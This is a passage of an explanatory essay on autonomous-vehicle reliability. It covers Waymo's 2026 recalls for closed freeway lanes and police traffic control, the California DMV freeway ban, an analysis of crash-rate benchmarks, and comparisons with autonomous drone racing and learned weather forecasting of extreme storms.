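Waymo stopped freeway driving again and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside a closed area. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ability to help. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

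The recall report gives 25 June as the start of the return to freeways. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news articles, gives July, beginning with Phoenix on 29 July. The dates may refer to different stages, such as driving without passengers and then reopening the service.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the next recall documents, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The three incidents on 9 November therefore followed both a software fix and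 a new operating restriction.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for both testing and carrying passengers. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective action. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the order modified Waymo's permits but did not revoke them, so the taxis continued to operate on other streets.

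Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets, and said it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, it filed one recall for closed freeway lanes and another for manual traffic control. The company described these recalls as standard steps in a statement that appears in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

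Press reports disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, notes one report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the total in the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel. Rivers gives 4,488 for each November recall, covering both the fifth and sixth generations. The higher figure is almost certainly correct, since the lower one leaves out the sixth-generation cars.

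### Police directions

On 6 November, the day after the incident near Burlingame, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so debris could be cleared. In a "traffic break" like this, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep everyone behind it. A Waymo car passed the waiting traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

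Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first one confused him, but he saw police cars swerving with their lights on, concluded that they did not want anyone to pass, and stayed behind. This is an everyday example of knowledge-based behaviour, because Hogan worked out the purpose of an unfamiliar manoeuvre. A driver who has seen several traffic breaks only has to follow a rule.

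The manual-traffic recall concerns a different kind of failure. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo taxi obeyed a signal to stop, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the taxi moved forward without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's order while something blocked its view of the officer.

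This taxi read an officer's gesture, which Cummings had considered extremely difficult, but did not keep acting on the gesture. The mistake resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement. In both cases the car stopped using information it needed and had already collected.

Waymo said it knew of no other collision related to this fault. It began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo also said the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but that statement does not cover the crash at the junction.

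Software that remembers an order also needs a way to determine when it no longer applies. If the order stays in force until the officer cancels it, a car could remain at the junction after the officer has left. If the order expires after ten seconds, the car may drive into the same kind of crash. A person would check whether other drivers are still waiting, whether the traffic lights work again and whether the police car has gone.

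### How much reasoning each situation required

| Episode | What a driver has to do | SRKE level |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | Stop and wait for the arm to retract | Rule |
| Dead traffic lights | Stop, then take turns with other drivers | Rule, with some knowledge to judge whose turn it is |
| Flooded road | Judge whether the water is passable | Knowledge, or a rule to stop whenever in doubt |
| Ramp closed by signs | Obey the signs | Rule |
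| Lane closed by cones | Stay out, even where the gaps are wide enough for a car | Rule, rising to expertise if another hazard blocks the open lanes |
| Traffic break | Work out why police cars are weaving across the road | Knowledge the first time, a rule after that |
| Officer hidden from view | Continue to obey an order from someone out of sight | Rule, plus knowledge to judge when the order has lapsed |

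Most of these episodes involved a plain rule. This fits poorly with a simple reading of Cummings's scheme, which would predict failures mostly at the levels of knowledge and expertise. She had named tasks with well-established rules as possible candidates for automation, and few traffic rules are better established than the one on stopping for school buses.

But her argument about context can explain some of these cases. A rule is useful only if the system recognises when it applies, and roadworks vary in their layout, equipment and signs. A gap between two cones looks like a space a car can drive through. To see it as part of a barrier, the system needs some idea of what the people who put out the cones intended. On the Phoenix ramps and in the Bay Area lanes, the systems could therefore have misinterpreted the context, even though the rule is simple.

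By contrast, the cars detected the school bus, the flood and the hidden officer, and at first responded sensibly to all three. Better recognition would not have helped, because the software failed when it had to choose between what it had detected and some other consideration, or retain what it had detected a few seconds earlier.

### Repairing one case at a time

Cummings doubts that developers can ever finish repairing such failures one by one. Two problems returned after software fixes, which supports her view. The earlier rare-event arithmetic explains why a fleet keeps encountering new kinds of surprises, but these two problems were common. A company whose cars meet thousands of school buses a week has plenty of examples to learn from, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain violations that continued through 2026.

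The freeway incidents are harder to compare over time. Waymo's June report lists 13 cars that entered construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Rivers counts 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. The number of incidents per construction zone may therefore have fallen a good deal after the June update, but only Waymo has the records to calculate it.

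Repairs can also cause new failures. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed its prediction method, although the feature for making way for buses had existed for some time. The June freeway update gave construction zones more priority over other hazards. That should help when a car might otherwise avoid slow traffic by driving between cones, but it could make the car behave worse if the only escape from an imminent crash is through the cones. Any pair of hazards can conflict like this. With n kinds of hazard there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 kinds produce 45 possible conflicts and 20 produce 190. An engineer who corrects the car's handling of one pair has to check that the car still handles the others correctly.

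On the other hand, a fleet can learn from a single failure much faster than human drivers can. Waymo put the school-bus fix into every car in less than two weeks, and the June update took about as long. If each repair removes a large part of a problem and causes few new ones, fixing problems one at a time could make a fleet steadily safer, even if some failures always remain. All of these recalls are compatible with Waymo's argument that its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

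The scope of a repair matters more than the number of repairs. Waymo's update for manual traffic control was already complete when one of its cars tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280. The update covered officers at junctions, but these officers were controlling traffic from moving cars. A person who understands why drivers obey the police at a junction doesn't need a separate lesson for the freeway. If Waymo's software had learned the general idea, the update might have covered both situations.

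### Whether learning was at fault

It is tempting to treat these episodes as failures of machine learning, since Waymo uses a few large learned models. But Waymo does not publish its full planner, and a car could enter a closed lane for several reasons:

- A learned vision model may not recognise the cones or signs.
- A learned or hand-written predictor may misjudge what other road users will do.
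- Engineers may have given the wrong priority to one goal over another.
- A map may lack a planned closure.
- Remote staff or fleet managers may have sent the car there, or failed to keep it away.

The filings do little to identify the cause. In its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo left the cause field blank, although it described the defects elsewhere in the forms. The phrase "and/or" in the construction-zone report leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the roadworks or recognised them and gave something else priority. The remedy doesn't settle the question either. Waymo changed recognition, priorities, speed and its handling of planned closures at about the same time, so outsiders could not have told which change was responsible even if the incidents had stopped completely.

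The school-bus report comes closest to identifying a cause. Waymo had the feature for making way for buses before August 2025 but had not seen this behaviour until it changed the prediction method. This evidence comes from an intervention, so it is much stronger than an association. But the report does not specify whether the new method was learned or hand-written, and a hand-written predictor that made the same error would have had the same effect. An engineer may have chosen to let one goal override the stop arm.

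In each of these incidents, Waymo's separate verification layer also approved or failed to stop the path the car took. This may be because such a layer mainly checks for collisions, and a closed lane can be free of obstacles for a long way. If so, the fault lies partly in a safeguard that designers added because they did not fully trust machine learning.

Waymo could find out more by replaying its recordings and, for example, giving the planner a perfect description of the cones near Burlingame. If the simulated car stayed out of the lane, the fault would lie in recognition. If it still drove in, engineers could then change only the priorities. Outside researchers can run such tests on Alpamayo but not on Waymo's software.

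The California DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo could meet that condition with a better learned model, a hand-written rule or a more complete map.

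## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

The best evidence against Cummings's practical conclusion is the crash record of the same fleet that kept driving into closed lanes. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes over that distance with those of average human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
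|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. These counts include every injury crash, whoever was at fault.

The serious-injury figure is based on far fewer crashes. The published percentages imply three, compared with 58 expected. By the standard method for small counts, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. An earlier edition of Waymo's page, covering the period to December 2025, also implies three. The count therefore didn't rise over the next 100 million miles, but missing records may be part of the reason, since Waymo adds a crash to this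 category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the injury.

### How the benchmark works

Waymo builds the human figure for injury crashes in four steps:

1. Its researchers take police-reported crashes and miles driven from state records for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a fleet's.
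3. They allow for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The correction for unreported crashes makes only a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, and the reductions there are at least as large.

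The weighting by district matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used police reports for the whole urban area, without weighting, and got 1.27. The same correction raises that to 1.87, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 64% lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower. The two benchmarks also cover different years. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since a taxi that spends its day downtown shouldn't be compared with cars in the suburbs.

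Waymo's own figure is 55% below the human crash rate, even in a comparison that is unfairly harsh on Waymo. Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49, which covers all four cities they studied, is not corrected for unreported crashes, while Waymo's figure includes any alleged injury.

### Peer review and insurance claims

Waymo's researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their study of the first 56.7 million driverless miles found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Peer review makes an obvious error in the method less likely, but reviewers don't normally check a company's mileage records.

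Waymo's crash counts are easier to check than its self-reported mileage because they come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the report numbers. Its injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if it had overstated its miles more than fivefold, which is hard to believe.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims involving Waymo's cars with those involving human drivers. Such claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they are a better indication of responsibility, because people usually claim against the driver they blame. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. The lack of injury claims is weak evidence over so short a distance, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles.

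A second Swiss Re study, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Waymo describes the study on its page as still under peer review. The study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern equipment alone can't explain Waymo's advantage.

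### An independent count

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* still answered "We Don't Know". The strongest independent check so far is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which appeared as a preprint that July.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as contact with a parking-gate arm. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human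 driver.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same cities, again excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

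The study isn't wholly independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies that operate the cars write the crash descriptions, nearly all of which contained redactions. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The study counts the "maybe" cases against Waymo, which makes its estimate somewhat cautious.

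Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated car was the main contributor to each crash. They found that it was, or may have been, in 10 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, or about 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are the main contributor in half of their own crashes, their rate is about 2.0 per million miles, and Waymo's would be around 90% lower.

### Where the comparison stops

Both benchmarks cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its figures can't be used to assess the California DMV's concern about freeways. The figures also come from a handful of cities with little or no snow. Within those cities, the weighting adjusts for differences in district but not in time of day or weather. A company can pause its service during a flood or a power cut, while the human figures include people who had to drive anyway.

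Empty cars produce a different bias, because crashes involving them have fewer people to hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Six of those 31 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied cars. If the empty cars had carried passengers and been in such crashes at the same rate as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. A similar adjustment would lower Waymo's headline figure from 82% to about 75%. The airbag figures don't need this adjustment, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

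Waymo's total also pools many versions of its software. Subtracting its December figures from its June figures gives about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in the first half of 2026, slightly below the earlier 0.71, though the June figures include Atlanta and the December ones do not. These figures show no sign that the average rate is getting worse as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars.

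An average crash rate over past versions can't show that the next release is safe. But if a release made the cars crash as often as people, it would soon be obvious. The fleet drives about 3.5 million miles a week, which at the human benchmark rate would produce about 13 injury crashes instead of two. A fault that appears only around school buses could go unnoticed in the same figures for years.

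The effect of human help is harder to separate out, because the crash data don't show how many crashes Waymo's remote staff prevented. Cummings calls the cars far from autonomous because they rely on such help, according to a machine-made and possibly inaccurate transcript on the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* podcast page. The statistics describe a combined system of software, maps, restrictions and people. They are strong evidence that this system is safer than average human driving on the streets it serves, but they don't show that the software could be as safe on its own.

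Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody has reliable figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so fleets can't be compared with them directly. Those drivers would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the human average to match Waymo's.

### What the miles show about deaths

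Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the distance too short. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

Six vehicle involvements don't equal six deaths, because a fatal crash between two vehicles counts twice. Koopman (2023), in testimony to Congress, put the national average at about one death per 100 million miles, which gives 2.7 deaths. Vehicle involvements are the better measure for a single fleet, since any fatal crash that includes one of its cars counts against it.

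Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so its cars can have been in at most three fatal crashes, unless some police reports are still missing. The probability that a fleet with the human rate would be in so few depends on the exact number:

| Fatal crashes | Probability of this many or fewer, if six are expected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 15.1% |

With no deaths or only one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With two or three, Waymo's record would look better than that of human drivers, but it wouldn't be enough to show that Waymo is safer. The expected number of deaths may also be too high for the streets where Waymo drives. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and people are less likely to die in crashes at low speeds.

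Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation popularised a way to calculate the necessary distance in 2016. If a fleet has no fatal crashes at all, the number of miles needed to show with confidence C that its rate is below F is

M = −ln(1 − C) / F

A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal-crash rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes much more driving, because it requires about 96 fatal crashes. A fleet with half the human rate would have to drive 8.7 billion miles to accumulate that many, which would take about 47 years at Waymo's recent pace.

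Simulation can supply evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only known crashes, so they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

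In the podcast, apparently recorded in early 2025, Cummings said Waymo would need to drive at least 250 million miles before it could be compared with human drivers. The fleet has now passed that distance. Her figure is about right for comparing deaths but far too high for injuries, which are much more common. She also noted that people drive a trillion or more miles each year, but that doesn't prevent a comparison. Once the human sample is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's crash count.

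### Cummings's own crash analysis

Cummings and Bauchwitz's *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis* used official data on three companies that operated in California. The study covered more than 200 crashes between December 2021 and November 2023, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). Average human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the interstates, and rideshare drivers had nearly 1,400. Waymo had about 1,000, Cruise as many as 3,000, and Zoox as many as 4,000.

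These rates seem to contradict the IIHS study, but differences in definition probably explain most of the gap for Waymo. At the time, companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes were serious enough for a person to report, which would lower its rate from 1,000 to 180. The human rate of 224 also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. At the usual 1.8 vehicles per crash, it becomes about 400, close to the 406 in the IIHS study. After both adjustments, Waymo's rate is less than half the human one.

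Cummings herself considered the rates scientifically invalid and turned to causes instead. The headings in her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, are perception, struck-from-behind, planning, and unexpected actions by others. Land Line gives these results for the three companies together:

- **Struck from behind:** nearly half of the crashes, about twice the share among human drivers.
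- **Perception:** the car failed to detect an object in 10% of crashes. About half involved the opposite error, in which it detected something that wasn't there.
- **Unexpected actions by others:** nearly a third.
- **Planning:** Land Line gives no figure.

Cummings connects the first two results, arguing that a car that brakes for a non-existent object surprises the driver behind, who may then hit it. The danger is plausible, and NHTSA was investigating Zoox for sudden braking. But a high share of rear-end crashes doesn't mean a high rate. In Waymo's latest figures, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with only about 17% in the human benchmark, yet Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes when human drivers would have had 169. Waymo's share is higher because its other kinds of crash fell even more. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind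 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the difference could be due to chance.

The crashes that began with somebody else's unexpected action bear more directly on top-down reasoning. Bad decisions by other people, such as running a red light, were the main factor. In a substantial number of cases, however, the automated car failed to drive defensively. A competent city driver expects other drivers to make mistakes when they back out of driveways or open their doors after parking. Some automated cars detected a vehicle backing out but neither slowed down nor sounded the horn, and others hit the doors of drivers who had just parked.

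Other public data provide little more information about causes. Companies testing in California must report disengagements, in which the software or a test driver ends automated driving. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023 had distinct descriptions. The study could sort the failures by function, such as perception or planning, but generally couldn't establish the root cause.

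### Other fleets

No comparable record exists for any other company. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Cruise's driverless cars were in 41 crashes that the researchers considered reportable or possibly reportable, but their risk can't be estimated from this count without knowing how far the cars drove.

Tesla's crash record is the hardest to interpret. Land Line reported in March 2025 that the company accounted for 84% of the more than 2,000 crashes in the federal database. That database includes crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need a person at the wheel, and Tesla has sold many cars with such systems. Its share may therefore reflect how many of its cars are in use more than how they drive. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one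 day after its launch in Austin, far too soon for meaningful statistics. Waymo's results can't be applied to Tesla's cars, which use different sensors and software.

### How a safe fleet can keep failing

Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes the law professor Matthew Wansley's warning that automated vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make". That can be true of a fleet that crashes much less often overall, because most crashes happen in ordinary situations. Waymo's figures by crash type show where it gains most:

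| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |

A car that monitors every direction, reacts quickly, and has no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone will avoid many crashes without understanding unusual situations. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often per mile.

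Attention may explain only part of Waymo's crash reduction. Streetsblog SF's *Autonomous Vehicles Really Aren't Perfect* (2020) describes an earlier IIHS estimate that driverless cars would almost certainly avoid only about 34% of crashes. That figure excludes crashes caused by errors in predicting other people or in choosing a speed or following distance, which better sensing and sobriety wouldn't prevent. Waymo's reduction is about twice as large, so its cars probably also benefit from driving cautiously and predicting common behaviour well, especially at junctions. This counts against a strong version of Cummings's argument, in which ordinary city driving requires a kind of reasoning that learned systems lack.

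Unusual scenes have little effect on such totals, so a regulator who looked only at the total would hardly notice if a fleet got worse at handling them. Suppose a car meets one every 100,000 miles, handles one in ten badly, and causes an injury in one of every 20 failures. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet about 2,700 unusual scenes, fail in 271 of them and cause 14 injury crashes. If it handled twice as many of them badly, its total would rise from 183 injury crashes to 197, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

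Many such failures never enter crash statistics. The 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 happened on freeways, which the benchmark excludes, and Waymo says they caused no collisions. They could still have hurt people working there. Estimating that risk would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars approached a closed freeway lane during those 40 days. The failure rate would be 1 in 100 if they made 1,100 approaches, but 1 in 10,000 if they made 110,000.

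Freeway mileage would not be an adequate substitute for the number of times a car approaches roadworks, because 100 miles of driving can include no roadworks or ten sets of them. A comparison with people would also need the number of human drivers who enter closed lanes, including those who drive out again without hitting anything. Waymo already publishes its mileage and could also publish how often its cars approach roadworks. The DMV could ask for that figure before reopening the freeways.

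## Evidence from medicine, weather forecasting, drone racing and weapons

Driving often combines ambiguity with a tight deadline, and other fields help to separate ambiguity from time pressure. A racing drone has to react very quickly, but the course and the goal stay the same. Hospital staff often have hours to act on a warning, but what a patient's record means depends partly on how the staff work.

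### Racing drones

Drone-racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) described Swift, an autonomous drone that raced at the level of human champions. One neural network found the gates in the camera image, and software combined these detections with a map of the track and motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position. A second network turned this estimate into flight commands. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for progress and for keeping the next gate in view. The researchers then measured how real flights differed from simulated ones, added the differences to the simulator and trained the network further.

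Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220. At 22 m/s, roughly its top speed, a drone travels 0.9 m in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 m in 220. But the researchers controlled the track and hardware, and used an external motion-capture system to collect training data. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift could fail if the track's appearance changed.

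A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 took away several of these advantages. The organisers designed the track and the drone, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external positioning. The winner came from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. According to Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, it worked like this:

1. The camera took 90 pictures a second. For each one, software predicted where the gates should appear and cropped the picture to that area.
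2. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to gates, and a program located the corners.
3. Software discarded corners that did not fit the prediction and calculated the drone's position from the rest.
4. A filter combined this position with the motion sensor's readings.
5. A small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, turned the result into motor commands 500 times a second.

The last network learned in a simulator that randomly varied the drone's physical properties, such as drag and motor response, by up to 50%. The drone reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) and completed two laps of 11 gates in 16.6 seconds. It beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats. None of the three recorded a finishing time, and neither did the drone in the final. In another heat, two human pilots finished in 19.1 and 19.7 seconds. Two other autonomous drones lost to human pilots in the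 quarter-finals without finishing.

These results show that learned systems can cope with rapid change. Learning may also have made the drones less brittle. Kaufmann and colleagues found that traditional planning and control methods matched or beat Swift under idealised conditions, but their performance collapsed when their assumptions didn't hold. In Abu Dhabi, a team with separate planning and control modules reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The two teams' systems differed in many other ways, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of learning alone.

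However, high speed doesn't necessarily mean high uncertainty. In drone racing, the gates don't move, and most of a drone's motion results from commands that its own software issues. A self-driving car has to allow for other drivers' decisions to speed up, brake or turn.

The Delft drone also used expectation to fill in missing information, an ability that Cummings calls top-down. On ten flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images. The drone could finish with half of its images corrupted because its software predicted its position and rejected measurements that didn't fit the prediction. On the worst flight, it travelled more than 25 m without a valid image and passed through one gate before it hit another. Engineers built this mechanism by hand, and it relied on gates of a known shape in known places. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt to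 gates of other shapes without training.

The same drone could not detect other drones. In a race among four autonomous drones, it caught up with slower ones and flew into one. By January 2026 the Delft team had improved enough to win the multi-drone title, according to A2RL, the racing league. At that event the human champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from another team, TII Racing, by five heats to four. TII's drone had flown the fastest lap of the championship, but in the last heat it hit a gate and couldn't recover.

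Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats while he flew cleanly, and benefited when it occasionally crashed. Swift could not have used this strategy, because it had no information about its opponent and flew equally hard whether it was ahead or behind. A TII researcher told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting, or air disturbed by a nearby drone, could also make a drone lose control.

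Success in a race also requires much less reliability than driving does. The most reliable Delft network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). At about 23 seconds per flight, it failed roughly once every three minutes in the air, although most of the failures came from development work or hardware.

### Storms missing from the training data

Weather forecasters have more time than racing pilots, and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. But the next storm may be stronger than any on record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines gray swans as plausible extreme events that nobody has observed.

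In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from a learned weather model's training data and then tested the model on strong cyclones. It failed to forecast them. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model forecast strong cyclones in that basin better, because its training data still included similar storms from elsewhere.

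The model probably failed because every storm left in the training data stayed below a certain strength. If a model predicts that storms stop strengthening at that point, it will be right about all of them, so training never corrects the mistake. If strong storms from another ocean remain in the data, the model can learn how they develop and apply this in a new place, since the physics is the same. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) cites a paper on Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 whose title contrasts this ability, "translocation", with "extrapolation" to events stronger than any in the training data.

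This is unusually clear evidence that missing examples can cause a failure, because the researchers changed the training data themselves. It supports Cummings's view that learned systems depend on resemblance to their examples. But the result from the second ocean shows that the resemblance can be fairly abstract, and that a system doesn't need training examples from every place. In terms of the earlier rare-event calculation, storms in different oceans seem to belong to one family.

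Physics-based forecasts have an advantage, in principle, in predicting record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that the equations of atmospheric motion apply in the same way when weather exceeds a historical record, whereas learned models have only a few decades of past weather to learn from. An earlier worldwide assessment concluded that learned models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented conditions.

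Newer studies dispute this. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report that learned models beat the main European physics-based system at forecasting record-breaking heat in every region and at every forecast length they considered. They attribute many of the earlier negative findings to comparing single forecasts that estimate different quantities.

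Suppose there is a 20% chance of 45°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 38°C, and the local record is 42°C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast the mean, 39.4°C, and so appear unable to predict a record. A probabilistic model, which produces many possible outcomes, can give the correct 20% chance of a record.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a learned model, could be scored on 41 storms from 2025, and it beat the physics-based system at locating about 90% of them. Its average score means it typically gave a storm's actual position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the physics-based system did. But FGN and GenCast, another learned model, tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based system forecast more accurately.

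The weak winds may come from the training data. Both models were trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the strongest winds in cyclones. Further training on another dataset reduced this bias but did not remove it.

None of these newer results contradicts the withheld-cyclone experiment, because the models had seen severe cyclones in training. Heat records are also often local. A temperature that is unprecedented in one city may be common in another, so a model could forecast it through translocation. Forecasting a storm or heatwave more extreme than any in the training data, from any part of the world, would be a much harder test.

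Researchers may be able to generate some of the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal slightly changed the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model, and the simulated storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012), with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest such storms could serve as training data, although a system trained on them would also learn any errors in the weather model.

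### What a sepsis alarm measures

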